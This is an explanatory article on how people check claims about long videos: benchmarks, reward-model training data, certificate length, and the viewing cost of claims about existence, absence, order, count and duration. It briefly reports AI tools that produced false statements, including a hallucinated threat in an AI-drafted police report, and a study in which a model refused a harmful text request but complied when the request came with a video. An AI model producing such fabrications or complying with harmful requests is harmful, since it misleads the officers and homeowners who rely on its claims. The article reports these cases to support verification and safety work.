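# Human verification of claims about long videos: locating events and the cost of watching

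## What does checking a claim about a long video involve?

Human verification of a video claim means having a person decide whether the claim is true. A claim is a single statement that is either true or false, such as "the man leaves before the alarm sounds". A rater is a person who judges claims, usually for pay. A rater who also writes questions or labels footage is usually called an annotator. The videos last from several minutes to a few hours, and many of the claims about them now come from AI models that take video as input.

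### Where the claims come from

Home cameras are a familiar source of claims about long videos. Gemini for Home, Google's AI service for its Nest cameras, writes short descriptions of camera events and a daily summary called Home Brief, and it lets owners search their recordings in ordinary language, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*. One of the sample questions in Droid Life's *Gemini for Home Becomes Ultimate Pet Spy* (2026) is "Did the dog go on the couch today?" A yes or no answer is a claim about a whole day of footage, and the owner asked to avoid watching it. Android Authority reported on a user who rejected a Home Brief because nobody had been home for the entire 24 hours. That user could spot the mistake without watching any footage, but a rater looking at a stranger's video rarely has such outside knowledge.

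Incident reports carry higher stakes. Hundreds of US police departments use Draft One, a tool from the body-camera maker Axon that transcribes a camera's audio and drafts a report for the officer to edit and approve. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, describe a draft containing the claim that a person with a hidden firearm had earlier threatened a woman's life. On the recording, the woman said there had been no threats. An officer found the contradiction while testing the tool on a past case. Draft One uses only the audio, but Sims notes in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated* that a competing product, Code Four, also uses the footage. An officer reviewing a draft from that kind of tool has to check what people did as well as what they said.

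### What the judgements are for

The homeowner and the officer each check one recording, but AI developers need thousands of such judgements, partly to test models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the key. *HourVideo* (Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 12,976 questions about 500 first-person recordings, each 20 to 120 minutes long. Three human experts answered only 213 of the questions, covering 14 of the videos, because human evaluation is expensive. Their accuracy, 85.0%, is the human baseline against which models are compared. An expert who answers correctly is marked wrong if the key is wrong, so the remaining 15% may include errors in the key as well as the experts' own mistakes.

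The other large use is training. A reward model learns from human or AI judgements to score answers, and developers then use its scores to train another model. It usually learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same question and a label for the better one. For *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking answers to questions about images and videos and to prompts meant to test safety. They scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image or video, and ethical problems. The project produced more than 120,000 pairs.

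The standard training rule for a reward model is short. The model gives each answer a numerical score *r*, and training lowers the quantity

−log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(other)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, the quantity is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the rater was right. If a rater prefers a false account of a video, training pushes up the score of the false account just as it would a true one.

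Safety fine-tuning, which is meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers, uses the same kind of data. Safety pairs typically set a safe response against an unsafe one, according to the survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). Video needs its own pairs because caution learned from text does not always carry over. In *SafeVid*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) show a model refusing a harmful request in text but complying when the same request comes with a related video. Humans have labeled such cases, but mostly in short videos. For *VideoRewardBench*, a test set for reward models, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had three annotators vote on each of the 351 safety pairs. They excluded videos longer than ten minutes, and only 6.9% of the videos in the finished set run past five.

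Some developers don't use human raters at this stage. Wang and colleagues had a language model write the preferred answers from text descriptions of the videos. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, attribute the shortage of video preference data to the cost of annotation, and they took their training labels from the answer keys of existing question sets. The human work was then done earlier, by whoever made the keys, and an error in a key passes into the reward model.

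### Why footage is slow to check

A person can understand an image in a few hundred milliseconds, but a 30-second clip takes at least 15 seconds to watch, even at double speed. In *Much Ado About Time*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) use this contrast to explain why image-labelling methods become too expensive for video. They paid crowd workers to watch clips of about 30 seconds at double speed and answer yes-or-no questions about them. Watching took 14.1 seconds on average, and each question took another 1.15 seconds. With a single question, watching therefore took up more than nine tenths of the time. At the same speed, one question about an hour of footage would require half an hour of watching and roughly one second of answering.

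A long document also takes a long time to read, but a reader can search or skim it for a word. Nothing in a video marks where a dog appears until a person or a program has looked through the recording. Speech is a partial exception because it can be transcribed. An officer could search the transcript for "threats" and go to that point in the recording, but the same search would not find a shove or a nod.

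The difference between checking an image and checking a video is greatest when the claim is that something did not happen. A person can confirm in seconds that an object is absent from an image, but Sigurdsson and colleagues point out that the time needed for a video grows in proportion to its length.

Judging answers can take a long time even when there is no video to watch. In the MM-RLHF project, Zhang and colleagues report an average of more than eight minutes per question for the image tasks with long answers. Each long answer contains many claims, and the annotator has to compare several such answers closely. With video, the annotator also needs time to watch the footage.

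### Answering, verifying and authoring

Work on video questions involves three different jobs, and people often quote a figure for one as if it applied to another. An example of a question in the style of HourVideo is "What did the camera wearer do immediately after weighing tomatoes at the supermarket?"

Someone given only the question has to find the weighing, keep watching, and say what came next. Someone verifying an answer is also given the proposed answer, such as "picked up a bag of onions", and has to decide whether it is true. This gives them something to look for, but if the answer is false, there may be no onions anywhere in the video, and they have to decide when to stop looking.

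Authoring, which means writing a question together with its answer, requires the widest knowledge of the video. If the camera wearer weighed tomatoes twice, a question about weighing them can have two answers, and only an author who has seen both occasions will notice. For multiple-choice questions, the author must also write wrong options that are false for that particular video. Chandrasegaran and colleagues split the job into stages. A language model drafted most of the questions from existing written narrations of the footage. Seven trained annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that each question made sense for its video, that the given answer was right, and that the other options were wrong. After a further filtering step, four experts spent over 300 hours refining the remaining questions. For example, they changed "Where did the camera wearer leave the keys?" to specify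 the bike keys and the time after the wearer returned from shopping.

A human baseline like HourVideo's 85.0% measures how well people answer questions about a video. It is weak evidence of how often a rater would catch a false sentence in a model's summary, because that task involves verifying claims rather than answering questions. It also doesn't directly measure how many flawed questions remain in the benchmark.

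### Multiple choice and chance level

Most accuracy figures in this field come from multiple-choice questions because a program can mark a chosen letter, while Chandrasegaran and colleagues note that automatic marking of free-form answers remains difficult. Chance level, the accuracy that blind guessing would reach, is 20% with five options, 25% with four, and 50% for a true-or-false judgement.

Scores from different formats are therefore not directly comparable. Suppose, as a simplification, that a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With chance level *c*, expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. An accuracy of 85% then corresponds to knowing about 81% of the answers with five options, 80% with four, and 70% on true-or-false questions. In practice, people can often rule out an option or two before guessing, so these shares are more likely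 too high than too low.

Being able to rule out options is also the main reason choosing among them is easier than judging a claim on its own. One HourVideo template asks for a list of the people the camera wearer dealt with at a drugstore. Given five lists, a rater who remembers a pharmacist can reject every list without one, and if only one list remains, it must be the answer, even if the rater hasn't seen the whole visit. If a model's summary instead states that the wearer dealt with a cashier and a pharmacist and nobody else, the rater has no other lists to compare it with and no guarantee that it is correct. To accept the claim, the rater has to account for the entire visit. Wrong options that differ from the truth in one small detail can make the choice harder, but the rater still knows that exactly one of the five is right.

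Preference labels are also somewhat easier to give. Wei and colleagues distinguish pairwise reward models, which rank answers against each other, from pointwise ones, which score each answer alone, and the same distinction applies to human raters. A rater comparing two answers only has to find the worse one, so the preferred answer can still be false. When all the answers to a question were equally poor, MM-RLHF's annotators were instructed to supply a correct answer themselves, which changed their task from verifying to writing.

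### Ways of watching

The simplest method is full viewing, watching the video from start to end at normal or higher speed. Double speed halves the time, and Sigurdsson and colleagues used it throughout on the grounds that workers could still perceive and label the actions accurately. Their clips showed household activities and lasted about half a minute, so the result does not show that people can stay attentive for an hour at that speed.

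Scrubbing means dragging along the timeline, or jumping between moments, instead of watching continuously. It is like skimming a page, except that the rater sees only the moments where the cursor stops. Even with short clips and instructions to watch carefully, the crowd workers used the player in different ways. They paused and jumped more often when they had more questions to answer, and seemed to hurry when they had only one.

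A rater can also go straight to a given time. If the claim is "the man leaves at 41:10", half a minute of footage may be enough to check it. Researchers call the amount of footage a claim requires its certificate length, which is the total length of the shortest set of clips that would convince a person. A time stamp shortens the search only for what happens at that time. To check "the man first leaves at 41:10", the rater also has to watch the preceding 41 minutes, because the man may have left earlier.

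### Accuracy and watching time

Any of these methods can be assessed by how accurate the resulting judgements are and how much watching time they took. For claims or multiple-choice questions, accuracy is the share of judgements that are correct. When raters report events instead, accuracy is measured by recall, the share of the events really present that a rater reports, and precision, the share of the reported events that are really present. If a video contains ten events and a rater reports eight, six of them real, recall is 60% and precision is 75%.

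Sigurdsson and colleagues measured both, along with the time taken, while varying how many questions a worker answered per viewing. The full list had 52 main questions about household activities. When each worker answered one question, the full list took 8.61 minutes of work per video, with a recall of 56.3% and a precision of 81.0%. When one worker answered all 52 together, it took 1.10 minutes, recall fell to 45.0% and precision rose to 86.4%. The second method took about an eighth of the time, but it missed more than half of the activities already known to be in the clips, even though they were only half a minute long.

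## How much of the video does a claim depend on?

The length of a video is a poor guide to how much of it someone has to watch to check a claim. In MAD, a dataset for matching written descriptions to moments in films, the videos average 110 minutes but the moments average only 4.1 seconds. *EgoSchema* (Mangalam et al., 2023) cites MAD when arguing that many tasks built on long videos require only a short part of them, and proposes measuring how much footage an answer depends on instead of how long the video is.

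### The temporal certificate

Their measure is certificate length. Its exact definition starts from the temporal certificate, the smallest set of subclips that is both necessary and sufficient to convince a human verifier that an answer is correct, without watching the rest of the video. If the clips run from *a*₁ to *b*₁, from *a*₂ to *b*₂ and so on, the certificate length is their total duration:

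*L* = (*b*₁ − *a*₁) + (*b*₂ − *a*₂) + …

"Necessary" here means that no clip can be dropped from the set, though a different set may also prove the claim. If a dog lies on the couch at nine o'clock and again at three, a clip of either occasion proves that it was there, and the certificate is the shorter clip.

The term comes from computational complexity theory, where a certificate is a piece of information that makes an answer quick to check, however hard it was to find. You can confirm that 101 × 103 = 10,403 by multiplying, but finding those two factors from the product takes longer. Mangalam and colleagues separate finding from checking in the same way because they want to know how much video a person has to understand once someone has found the right part.

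A certificate is at least 0.1 seconds long, because people can't mark boundaries more finely than that. Two clips less than 5 seconds apart count as one, including the gap between them. Two 2-second clips therefore count as 8 seconds if the gap is 4 seconds, but only 4 seconds if the gap is 6 seconds. When a fact has to be confirmed at several places, the annotator uses reasonable judgement to decide how much to include.

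### What the verifier may take for granted

The length of a certificate also depends on what the verifier knows before watching. Mangalam and colleagues tell the verifier about conventions that hold throughout a dataset, which they call "meta-rules". Their main example is Kinetics-400, where every clip belongs to exactly one of 400 action classes. If a 10-second clip is labeled "skiing", a verifier who knows this rule needs only a few frames of someone skiing to rule out the other 399 classes, so the certificate is a fraction of a second long. Without the rule, the certificate is the full 10 seconds, because the verifier has to check whether any of the other actions occurs.

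A verifier who knows that exactly one option is correct can use that fact like a meta-rule, so a benchmark answer may have a shorter certificate than the same words as a free-standing claim. EgoSchema's instructions to annotators allowed a wrong option to be merely less complete than the right one. Evidence that one option fits better than the other four can therefore be enough, even if it wouldn't establish every detail of that option.

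The verifier also may not know whom the claim is about. In *V2P-Bench*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the person or object in question on one frame of the video, for example with a box or an arrow. Such a mark can save a rater checking "he picks up the bag" from having to watch other footage to work out which of several men "he" is.

### Certificate lengths in practice

Mangalam and colleagues estimated certificate lengths for tasks from 15 datasets, including their own benchmark, EgoSchema, which has just over 5,000 questions about three-minute first-person clips. They sampled 100 EgoSchema questions at random. For each of the other datasets, people worked for at least two hours in total and covered every labelled class. The median certificate length for EgoSchema was about 100 seconds, or more than half of the clip. That was 5.7 times as long as for the next dataset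 and 10 to 100 times as long as for the rest. Across the datasets, certificate length was only weakly related to clip length.

The 100 seconds comes from questions selected for long certificates, so it doesn't show how much footage an ordinary claim needs. Annotators rejected every question with a certificate under 30 seconds and every question about how often something happened. Their first round of checks, which also covered whether the options were correct, left only about one question in four or five. The language models that drafted the questions were also told to ask about long parts of the video. The result does show that people can write questions with long certificates if they select for them.

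People can also choose the right option after watching less footage than the certificate suggests they need. Those given less than a minute per question, including reading time, answered 67% correctly.

*VideoACE* (2026), a benchmark about brief actions, compares its 1,000 questions with another 1,000 written independently about the same 100 videos. One of its questions is about where a man touches himself just before pointing, and the evidence lasts a fraction of a second. The median duration of the evidence is 0.90 seconds for the VideoACE questions and 3.00 seconds for the others. Both medians are far below EgoSchema's, and the threefold difference between them must come from the questions, since the videos are the same.

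### Continuous certificate length

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VideoOdyssey*, replaced the sum of the clips with a single unbroken stretch. Their benchmark uses 100 videos, all longer than an hour. They define continuous certificate length as the length of video a person must watch continuously to answer a question definitively. In practice, their annotators marked the shortest interval containing all the necessary evidence, from the start of the earliest piece to the end of the latest:

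*C* = latest *b* − earliest *a*.

Suppose the claim is "the man leaves in the coat he arrived in". He arrives between 10:00 and 10:05 in the recording and leaves between 50:05 and 50:10. The original certificate length is the total length of the two clips, 10 seconds. The continuous certificate length also includes the 40 minutes between them, so it is 40 minutes and 10 seconds, or 241 times as long.

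A rater with both time stamps could check that claim in well under a minute, because it doesn't matter what the man wore in between. If the claim were "the man kept his coat on the whole time", the 40 minutes would matter, and both measures would include them. A person therefore doesn't always have to watch the whole interval that the annotators marked, despite the wording of the definition. A rater who knows where the evidence is needs to watch at least the total length of the clips, and never more than the stretch that contains them all.

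He and colleagues changed the measure to reflect sustained attention. They argue that adding up clips works for isolated evidence but misses the effort of following people and events over a long time. Their example is counting how many times a man appears in a surveillance recording. The viewer has to find the moments when he is visible and also make sure that he was absent the rest of the time.

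The example is a weaker objection to the original measure than it seems, because Mangalam and colleagues require the clips to convince the verifier without further watching. Clips of the man's appearances don't do that, so on a strict reading the original certificate already covers the whole recording. The two measures differ most when a few distant moments settle the claim, as with the coat. In those cases the continuous figure is closer to the memory and tracking needed by someone who watches the video in order, and the sum is closer to the work of a rater who can jump between moments.

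*VideoZeroBench* (2026), a set of 500 questions about videos averaging 11 minutes, groups its questions by "minimal evidence span", the shortest coverage of the timeline needed to answer them. The long-range group has 129 questions. Some require extended watching and others require combining information from distant moments, so the size of the group doesn't show how many of its questions a rater with time stamps could check quickly.

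### Video length and evidence length

He and colleagues also measured the continuous certificates of 17 other benchmarks, using 100 random questions from each and more than four hours of annotation per benchmark. The table shows five of these. CG-Bench, LVBench and Video-MME cover many kinds of video, and InfiniBench uses films and television shows. LVOmniBench questions require sound as well as images. VideoOdyssey-V is the part of VideoOdyssey that tests vision alone.

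| Benchmark | Average video (minutes) | Average continuous certificate (minutes) | Certificate as a share of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Bench | 27.1 | 0.3 | 1% |
| LVOmniBench | 34.5 | 0.8 | 2% |
| LVBench | 68.4 | 4.1 | 6% |
| InfiniBench | 52.6 | 3.4 | 6% |
| Video-MME | 17.0 | 6.0 | 35% |
| VideoOdyssey-V | 109.0 | 16.0 | 15% |

The shares in the last column are the average certificate length divided by the average video length, so they don't describe a typical question. Questions about longer videos don't always depend on more footage. Video-MME's videos are a quarter as long as LVBench's, yet its questions depend on a longer stretch of footage. In CG-Bench, the average question about a 27-minute video depends on about 18 seconds of it. Small differences between benchmarks mean little, because most of these figures are based on 100 questions each and a few very long certificates can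 raise an average.

Most questions in VideoOdyssey-V depend on a small part of the video, even though its annotators were told to write as many long-context questions as possible. Of its 1,618 questions, 539 have a certificate under half a minute and another 382 have one between half a minute and three minutes. Together these are 57% of the total, so the median is below three minutes. The average is much higher, at 16 minutes, and at least 5 of those minutes come from the 137 questions that need an hour or more.

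### How consistently people mark the evidence

Fourteen trained annotators wrote the VideoOdyssey questions and marked the intervals, and a reviewer then checked each answer using only the marked footage. The marking was stable. An independent re-annotation of all the questions in VideoOdyssey-V put 97.8% of them in the same length range as before, out of five ranges. This is a lenient test because the ranges are wide, with one running from 15 minutes to 60.

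Temporal overlap (IoU) between the two sets of intervals is a stricter measure. It is the time two intervals share divided by the time they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. The mean was 0.932 and the median 1.0. Two 16-minute intervals offset by half a minute would score 0.94, while two 20-second intervals with the same offset would not overlap at all.

Stable marking shows that trained people can apply the rule in the same way, but not that a longer certificate makes a question harder. Human accuracy fell as certificates grew longer, but He and colleagues caution that difficulty also depends on the kind of reasoning and on the wrong answer options, so two questions with equally long certificates can differ widely in difficulty.

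### Removing one piece of evidence at a time

Removing an interval is a more direct test of whether it is necessary than marking it as such, which is a judgement. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) used this test in *TRACE* when building VES-Bench, a set of 600 four-option questions about the order or number of events in a video. AI models proposed each question and its evidence intervals, and annotators corrected the boundaries. A person and a separate vision model then each tried to answer the question with one interval missing, repeating this for every interval. A question passed only if both judged that each removal left too little evidence to identify the right option.

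For example, if a question depends on the order of three scenes, showing only two of them must leave at least two of the answer options possible. Of the roughly 820 candidate questions that reached this test, about 700 passed. The finished questions have an average of 3.4 evidence intervals of 16.2 seconds each, or about 55 seconds of evidence per question, in videos that average just over seven minutes. Averaged over the questions, the evidence takes up 13.7% of the video.

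Liu and colleagues also tested whether an AI system's answers depended on the marked intervals. They took 304 questions that their system had answered correctly after sampling every interval at least twice. Replacing the frames of one evidence interval with nearby frames from outside the evidence changed the answer in 78.0% of cases, compared with 6.9% when they masked a random segment that contained no evidence. The annotators had evidently marked footage that the answers depended on, at least for that system.

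The procedure still doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. An interval can pass the test even if half of it is unnecessary, because the test removes whole intervals and never trims them. A different set of clips may also be shorter. VES-Bench evidence is therefore not a certificate in EgoSchema's strict sense, and its intervals may be too long. For counting questions they may be too short, because they cover only the times when the event occurs, and He and colleagues would also require proof that it didn't occur at other times.

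### Using a model in place of a verifier

*Neptune* (Nagrani, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objects that the human certificate leaves out the time and effort annotators spend finding the right part of the video, requires expert annotators, and is subjective. The paper instead measures how much footage an AI model needs before it answers correctly.

The Neptune paper gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, a question with its options and a short clip from the middle of the video. It then lengthened the clip and added frames until the model chose the right answer, and used two further runs to rule out lucky guesses. On 129 questions from the paper's own benchmark, the model needed an average of 5.39 frames from a 21.22-second clip. On 129 EgoSchema questions, it needed an average of 1.6 frames from a 9.07-second clip. The human certificates for EgoSchema were about ten times as long as the clips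 the model needed.

Much of that difference may come from the different criteria for success. The human verifier has to be convinced, while the model only has to pick the right one of five options, which it can do with a plausible guess. Nagrani and colleagues note that EgoSchema has strong linguistic biases, which let a model do well without seeing the video. Repeating the run removes guesses that vary at random, but not guesses that are likely every time because of how the options are worded.

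The result depends on where the evidence is as well as how much of it there is, because every clip grows outward from the middle of the video. A 2-second event at the very start would require a clip of almost the full length, while the same event halfway through would require about 2 seconds.

Nagrani and colleagues add an effort score, which is the largest number of frames that gave a wrong answer divided by the smallest number that gave a right one. If the model fails with 4 frames and succeeds with 8, the score is 0.5. The average score was 0.47 for Neptune and 0.19 for EgoSchema. The score may be useful for comparing benchmarks, but it doesn't fill the gap they identified, because it doesn't measure how long a person would have to search.

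### Finding the evidence

Without a time stamp, a rater can spend far longer finding an event than checking the claim about it. If the event happens once and is equally likely to occur at any point, a rater watching from the start will reach it halfway through on average. In a 110-minute film, that is 55 minutes at normal speed to find a moment that lasts about 4 seconds.

Annotators can spend much longer on a question than its evidence lasts, even when a model has proposed which intervals to watch. The VES-Bench annotators had such proposals and still spent an average of 13.8 minutes on each candidate question, about 15 times the 55 seconds of evidence in a typical finished question and nearly twice the length of the average video. That time included adjusting boundaries and answering from incomplete sets of intervals, so a rater who only had to judge the answer would presumably be faster.

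To test the effect of removing the search, He and colleagues gave four AI models only the marked interval, at the same number of frames per minute as the full video. Overall accuracy rose by 2 to 10 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 67.6% on questions with less than half a minute of evidence, but fell from 45.8% to 34.7% on questions with an hour or more. The fall is less surprising given that the marked interval in those questions is itself a long video. The models see only a sample of frames, so the size of the gain can't be applied to people.

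### Certificates for false claims

All of these measures start from an answer that someone has already accepted as correct. A certificate is the footage that convinces a verifier that the answer is right, so a false claim has no certificate. To reject a false claim, a rater needs the certificate of the opposite claim, which can be much shorter or longer than the one the false claim would have if it were true.

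If the claim "the man leaves before the alarm sounds" is false, a few seconds showing him still in the room when the alarm goes off may be enough to disprove it, provided that the rater can assume he leaves only once. If "the dog went on the couch" is true, a second or two of footage proves it, but if it is false, the rater has to rule out every moment when the couch was in view. A table of certificate lengths for correct answers would list the couch claim among those that need the least footage to check.

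A rater judging a model's output doesn't know in advance which case applies. A timestamp from the model helps only if the claim is true. If the model says the dog was on the couch at 14:02, and the couch is empty then, the rater has learned only that the model cited the wrong evidence, because the dog may have been there at some other time.

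## Which kinds of claim are costly to check?

The claim about the dog on the couch is quick to prove and slow to refute, but for some other kinds of claim it is the other way round. The cost of checking a claim therefore depends on what kind of claim it is, as well as on the length of the video. Five kinds come up often in descriptions of video. Suppose a rater has to check one of each against a 60-minute recording from a shop's security camera:

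| Kind | Example | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A customer paid in cash | One cash payment | The whole hour without one |
| Absence | Nobody opened the stockroom door | The whole hour without an opening | One opening |
| Order | The delivery came before the alarm (each happened once) | Seeing the delivery first | Seeing the alarm first |
| Count | Exactly three people came in | Three people, and no fourth in the whole hour | A fourth person, or the whole hour with fewer than three |
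| Duration | The cashier was away for 12 minutes in total | Timing every absence | A total that passes 12 minutes, or falls short at the end |

The viewing times below are calculated for this invented recording, not measured. They assume that the rater watches from the start at normal speed, notices everything relevant and stops once the answer is certain. They also assume that events are brief and equally likely to happen at any moment. No published study appears to have timed people on matched claims of all five kinds, so the evidence on human error comes from separate experiments with different videos and tasks.

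### Existence

If one customer paid in cash, the rater reaches the payment after 30 minutes on average. If nobody did, the rater has to watch all 60 minutes, because the payment could have come in the last one. When a share *p* of such claims is true, the average viewing time for a recording of length *D* is

*p* × *D*/2 + (1 − *p*) × *D* = *D*(1 − *p*/2).

If 80% of claims are true, checking a claim takes 36 minutes on average. In a batch of 100 claims, the 20 false ones take 1,200 of the 3,600 minutes, or a third of the time.

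Repeated events shorten the search only when the claim is true. With *n* cash payments at independent random times, the first comes after *D*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 15 minutes for three payments. Accurate time stamps save even more time. If the model gives the right time for every true claim, the average checking time falls from 36 minutes to about 12, and the rater spends nearly all of it on the false claims.

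Stopping early saves less than it seems to. After 45 minutes, a rater checking the 100 claims, where each true claim is backed by one payment, has confirmed 60 of the 80 true ones. Of the remaining 40 claims, 20 are true and 20 are false, so a rater who stops then and marks them all false gets half of them wrong.

### Absence

The times are reversed for "nobody opened the stockroom door". A true claim takes the full hour, and a false one takes 30 minutes on average if the door opened once. The average is *D*(1 + *p*)/2, or 54 minutes when 80% of the claims are true. A more accurate model makes existence claims quicker to check but absence claims slower, because the checker less often finds a counterexample and stops early. A time stamp can't help prove an absence claim, since there is no moment to point to.

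A rater who misses the door opening because of a lapse in attention will accept the false claim that nobody opened it and reject the true claim that somebody did.

The closest measurements come from Sigurdsson and colleagues, whose crowd workers found only about half of the known household activities in half-minute clips. The clips contained an average of nine of the 157 listed activities. A worker who misses half of those is still right about roughly 97% of the activities left unticked, because most of them never happened. Accuracy would be lower for claims that something did not happen if those claims were often false. If 20 of 100 such claims are false and a rater misses half of the events that would refute them, the rater accepts 90 claims, 10 of which are false.

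People can also err in the other direction. Workers who had only a few questions per clip said they were concerned when every answer was "no", and Sigurdsson and colleagues suspected that these workers then ticked activities on weak evidence. The researchers therefore repeated questions whose answer they knew to be "yes" until about a third of the expected answers were positive. Recall rose from 53.2% to 57.9%, precision rose from 79.0% to 81.3%, and the time for a full set of questions fell from 4.6 to 3.6 minutes per video. A rater who receives only true absence claims may have the same problem, and mixing in some known events is an easy remedy.

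Adding raters helps, though with diminishing returns. When Sigurdsson and colleagues counted an activity as present if any worker had ticked it, three workers together found 76.7% of the known activities and five found 85.3%. If workers missed activities independently, the three-worker result would imply about 91% for five. Some activities were probably hard for everyone to notice, so when several raters agree that nothing happened, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

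Multiple-choice questions can make an absence claim much easier to check. One question from He and colleagues asks which of four modes of transport is never seen in a video: bike, train, ship or truck. Someone who has seen three of them can choose the fourth and stop watching.

### Order

Suppose the rater knows that the delivery and the alarm each happened exactly once. The rater can then judge the claim as soon as either one appears. Two random moments divide the hour into three parts that average 20 minutes each, so this takes 20 minutes on average, whether the claim is true or false. If the rater also has to confirm that the other event took place, the average is 40 minutes. If one of the events may never have happened, the rater may have to watch the full hour to find out.

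Knowing that an event happened only once saves a lot of watching, but it is itself a claim about the whole recording. Some ordinary words contain an absence claim of this sort, such as "first" in the earlier claim that the man first leaves at 41:10. Others are "last", "never" and "only":

- "The last customer left at minute 50" means that no customer left in the final 10 minutes.
- "He never came back" covers all the footage after he left.
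- "She was the only customer to pay in cash" covers the whole hour.

The direction of viewing can affect how long it takes to check a claim about last appearances. He and colleagues include a question that involves putting four students in the order of their last appearance. A viewer searching backwards from the end can stop looking for each student at the first sighting, but a viewer watching forwards has to keep looking in case the student returns.

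Ordering and counting questions also cover the longest stretches of footage in He and colleagues' VideoOdyssey-V. Their continuous certificates average 32.3 and 31.4 minutes, compared with 5.4 for recognizing an action and 1.3 for describing a scene. These figures include the gaps between pieces of evidence. A rater with time stamps can often skip those gaps when checking an order, but not when checking a count. This may partly explain why people scored 90.8% on ordering but only 74.3% on counting.

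A rater who doesn't write down times has to rely on memory for the order of events. In *Role of sparse episodic information in the progressive construction of event time*, Procida, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) had 28 people watch a 40-minute episode of the thriller series *24* and then mark on a timeline where each of 80 two-second clips belonged. They were much more precise than a group that had not seen the episode. But memory for order can be biased towards what makes sense. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people watched a film with its parts out of order. Asked when they had seen each clip, they tended to shift it towards its place in the story. A rater might similarly remember that a customer paid and then left, when the customer walked out with the goods and came back to pay.

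### Count

"At least three people came in" is an existence claim with three parts. If exactly three people came in, the third arrives after 45 minutes on average, and if six did, the third arrives after about 26. "Exactly three", which is what "three people came in" usually means in a summary, adds the claim that no fourth person came in, so proving it always takes the full hour. If six people came in, the rater can refute it when the fourth arrives, after about 34 minutes on average, but if only two did, the rater has to watch to the end.

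The rater also has to recognize repeats. Three arrivals could be three people, or one person who went out twice and came back. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) introduces EC-Bench, a set of counting and listing questions about videos longer than 30 minutes. One question asks how many times a program's logo appeared on screen. The annotators needed explicit rules for duplicates, including one that merged repeated appearances within 5 seconds. Without such a rule, two careful raters could correctly report different totals.

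In a sample of 117 EC-Bench questions, people who watched the videos gave the exact number for 83.0% of the counting questions. On the listing questions, their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 78.6%. Neither figure is precise, because the sample was small and divided between the two types. A rater can also reach the correct total from a wrong list, for example by missing one customer and counting another twice.

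The lower accuracy in long videos probably comes more from missed events, disagreements about what counts as a repeat, or errors in the answer key than from the counting itself. In *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026), 20 volunteers counted objects in 104 computer-generated scenes, each containing between 5 and 50 motionless cubes or spheres of one color. For each scene, they could step through ten frames from a five-second clip for as long as they liked. They gave the exact number 90.8% of the time, with accuracy falling from about 99% for the smallest counts to 85% for 40 objects and 74% for 50. Most answers in EC-Bench are between 1 and 8, a range in which the volunteers rarely made mistakes.

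The volunteers' answers were also within 10% of the true number 98.8% of the time, and the most common answer was right for every scene. One rater can therefore check "about 50" quite reliably, and several raters together can check "exactly 50", at least when nothing moves. Counting moving people is harder to study because someone has to establish the true number first. *Validation of the Block Walk Method for Assessing Physical Activity* compared observers' counts of people on sidewalks with counts from video, and found that the observers were less accurate when there were more people.

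We can learn little from existing human scores about how well people make large counts in video. In nine sets of video questions that Chapus and colleagues examined, the median correct answer to a counting question was never above five. People also don't always do badly at counting. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark about brief events, they scored above 80% on all four types of question, including counting.

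Changing what the rater counts can remove much of the problem with repeats. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Local Ecological Knowledge* measured a huge herd of buffalo by drawing a line across the video and counting the animals that crossed it. A program tracked most of them, and people looked for crossings it had missed. The researchers kept only tracks that began on one side of the line and ended on the other, which effectively eliminated double counting. The reviewers found it very difficult to watch the entire line at once, so the researchers divided the picture into parts. In the shop, a line across the doorway would give a reliable count of entries, but a customer who came in twice would still be counted twice.

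### Duration

To check the length of a single continuous event, a rater needs to find its start and its end. If a customer spent four minutes at the counter at a random point in the hour, a rater who watches from the beginning sees the visit end after 32 minutes on average. With time stamps for both moments, the rater needs only a few seconds of footage at each, provided they know that the customer didn't step away in between. Otherwise they have to watch all four minutes.

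A total takes much longer to check. To confirm that the cashier was away for 12 minutes in all, the rater has to find and time every absence, which takes the full hour. "At least 12 minutes" is quicker to check because the rater can stop when the running total reaches 12. The rater can also stop early when checking a comparison, such as whether the camera wearer spent more time cooking or playing the piano, which is one of the question templates from Chandrasegaran and colleagues. If the cashier has spent 25 minutes at the till and 5 on the phone in the first 45 minutes, the remaining 15 can't reverse the order.

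Totals also accumulate error, because people don't always mark the start and end of an event at the same moment. If each mark can be off by 5 seconds, the length of one visit can be off by 10 seconds, and the total of six absences by a minute. Raters therefore need to know how much error to allow. "About four minutes" might include a visit of three and a half minutes, but someone has to decide that before two raters can be expected to agree.

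No one seems to have published human error rates for duration claims about long videos. HourVideo includes questions about duration and the time between events, but Chandrasegaran and colleagues report human accuracy only for four broad groups of questions. Psychologists have instead studied how well people judge durations without a clock. In *Retrospective duration judgments of naturalistic events depend on memories of event boundaries*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people 80-second videos of everyday activities, then gave them a surprise memory test. On average, participants remembered the videos as shorter than they were.

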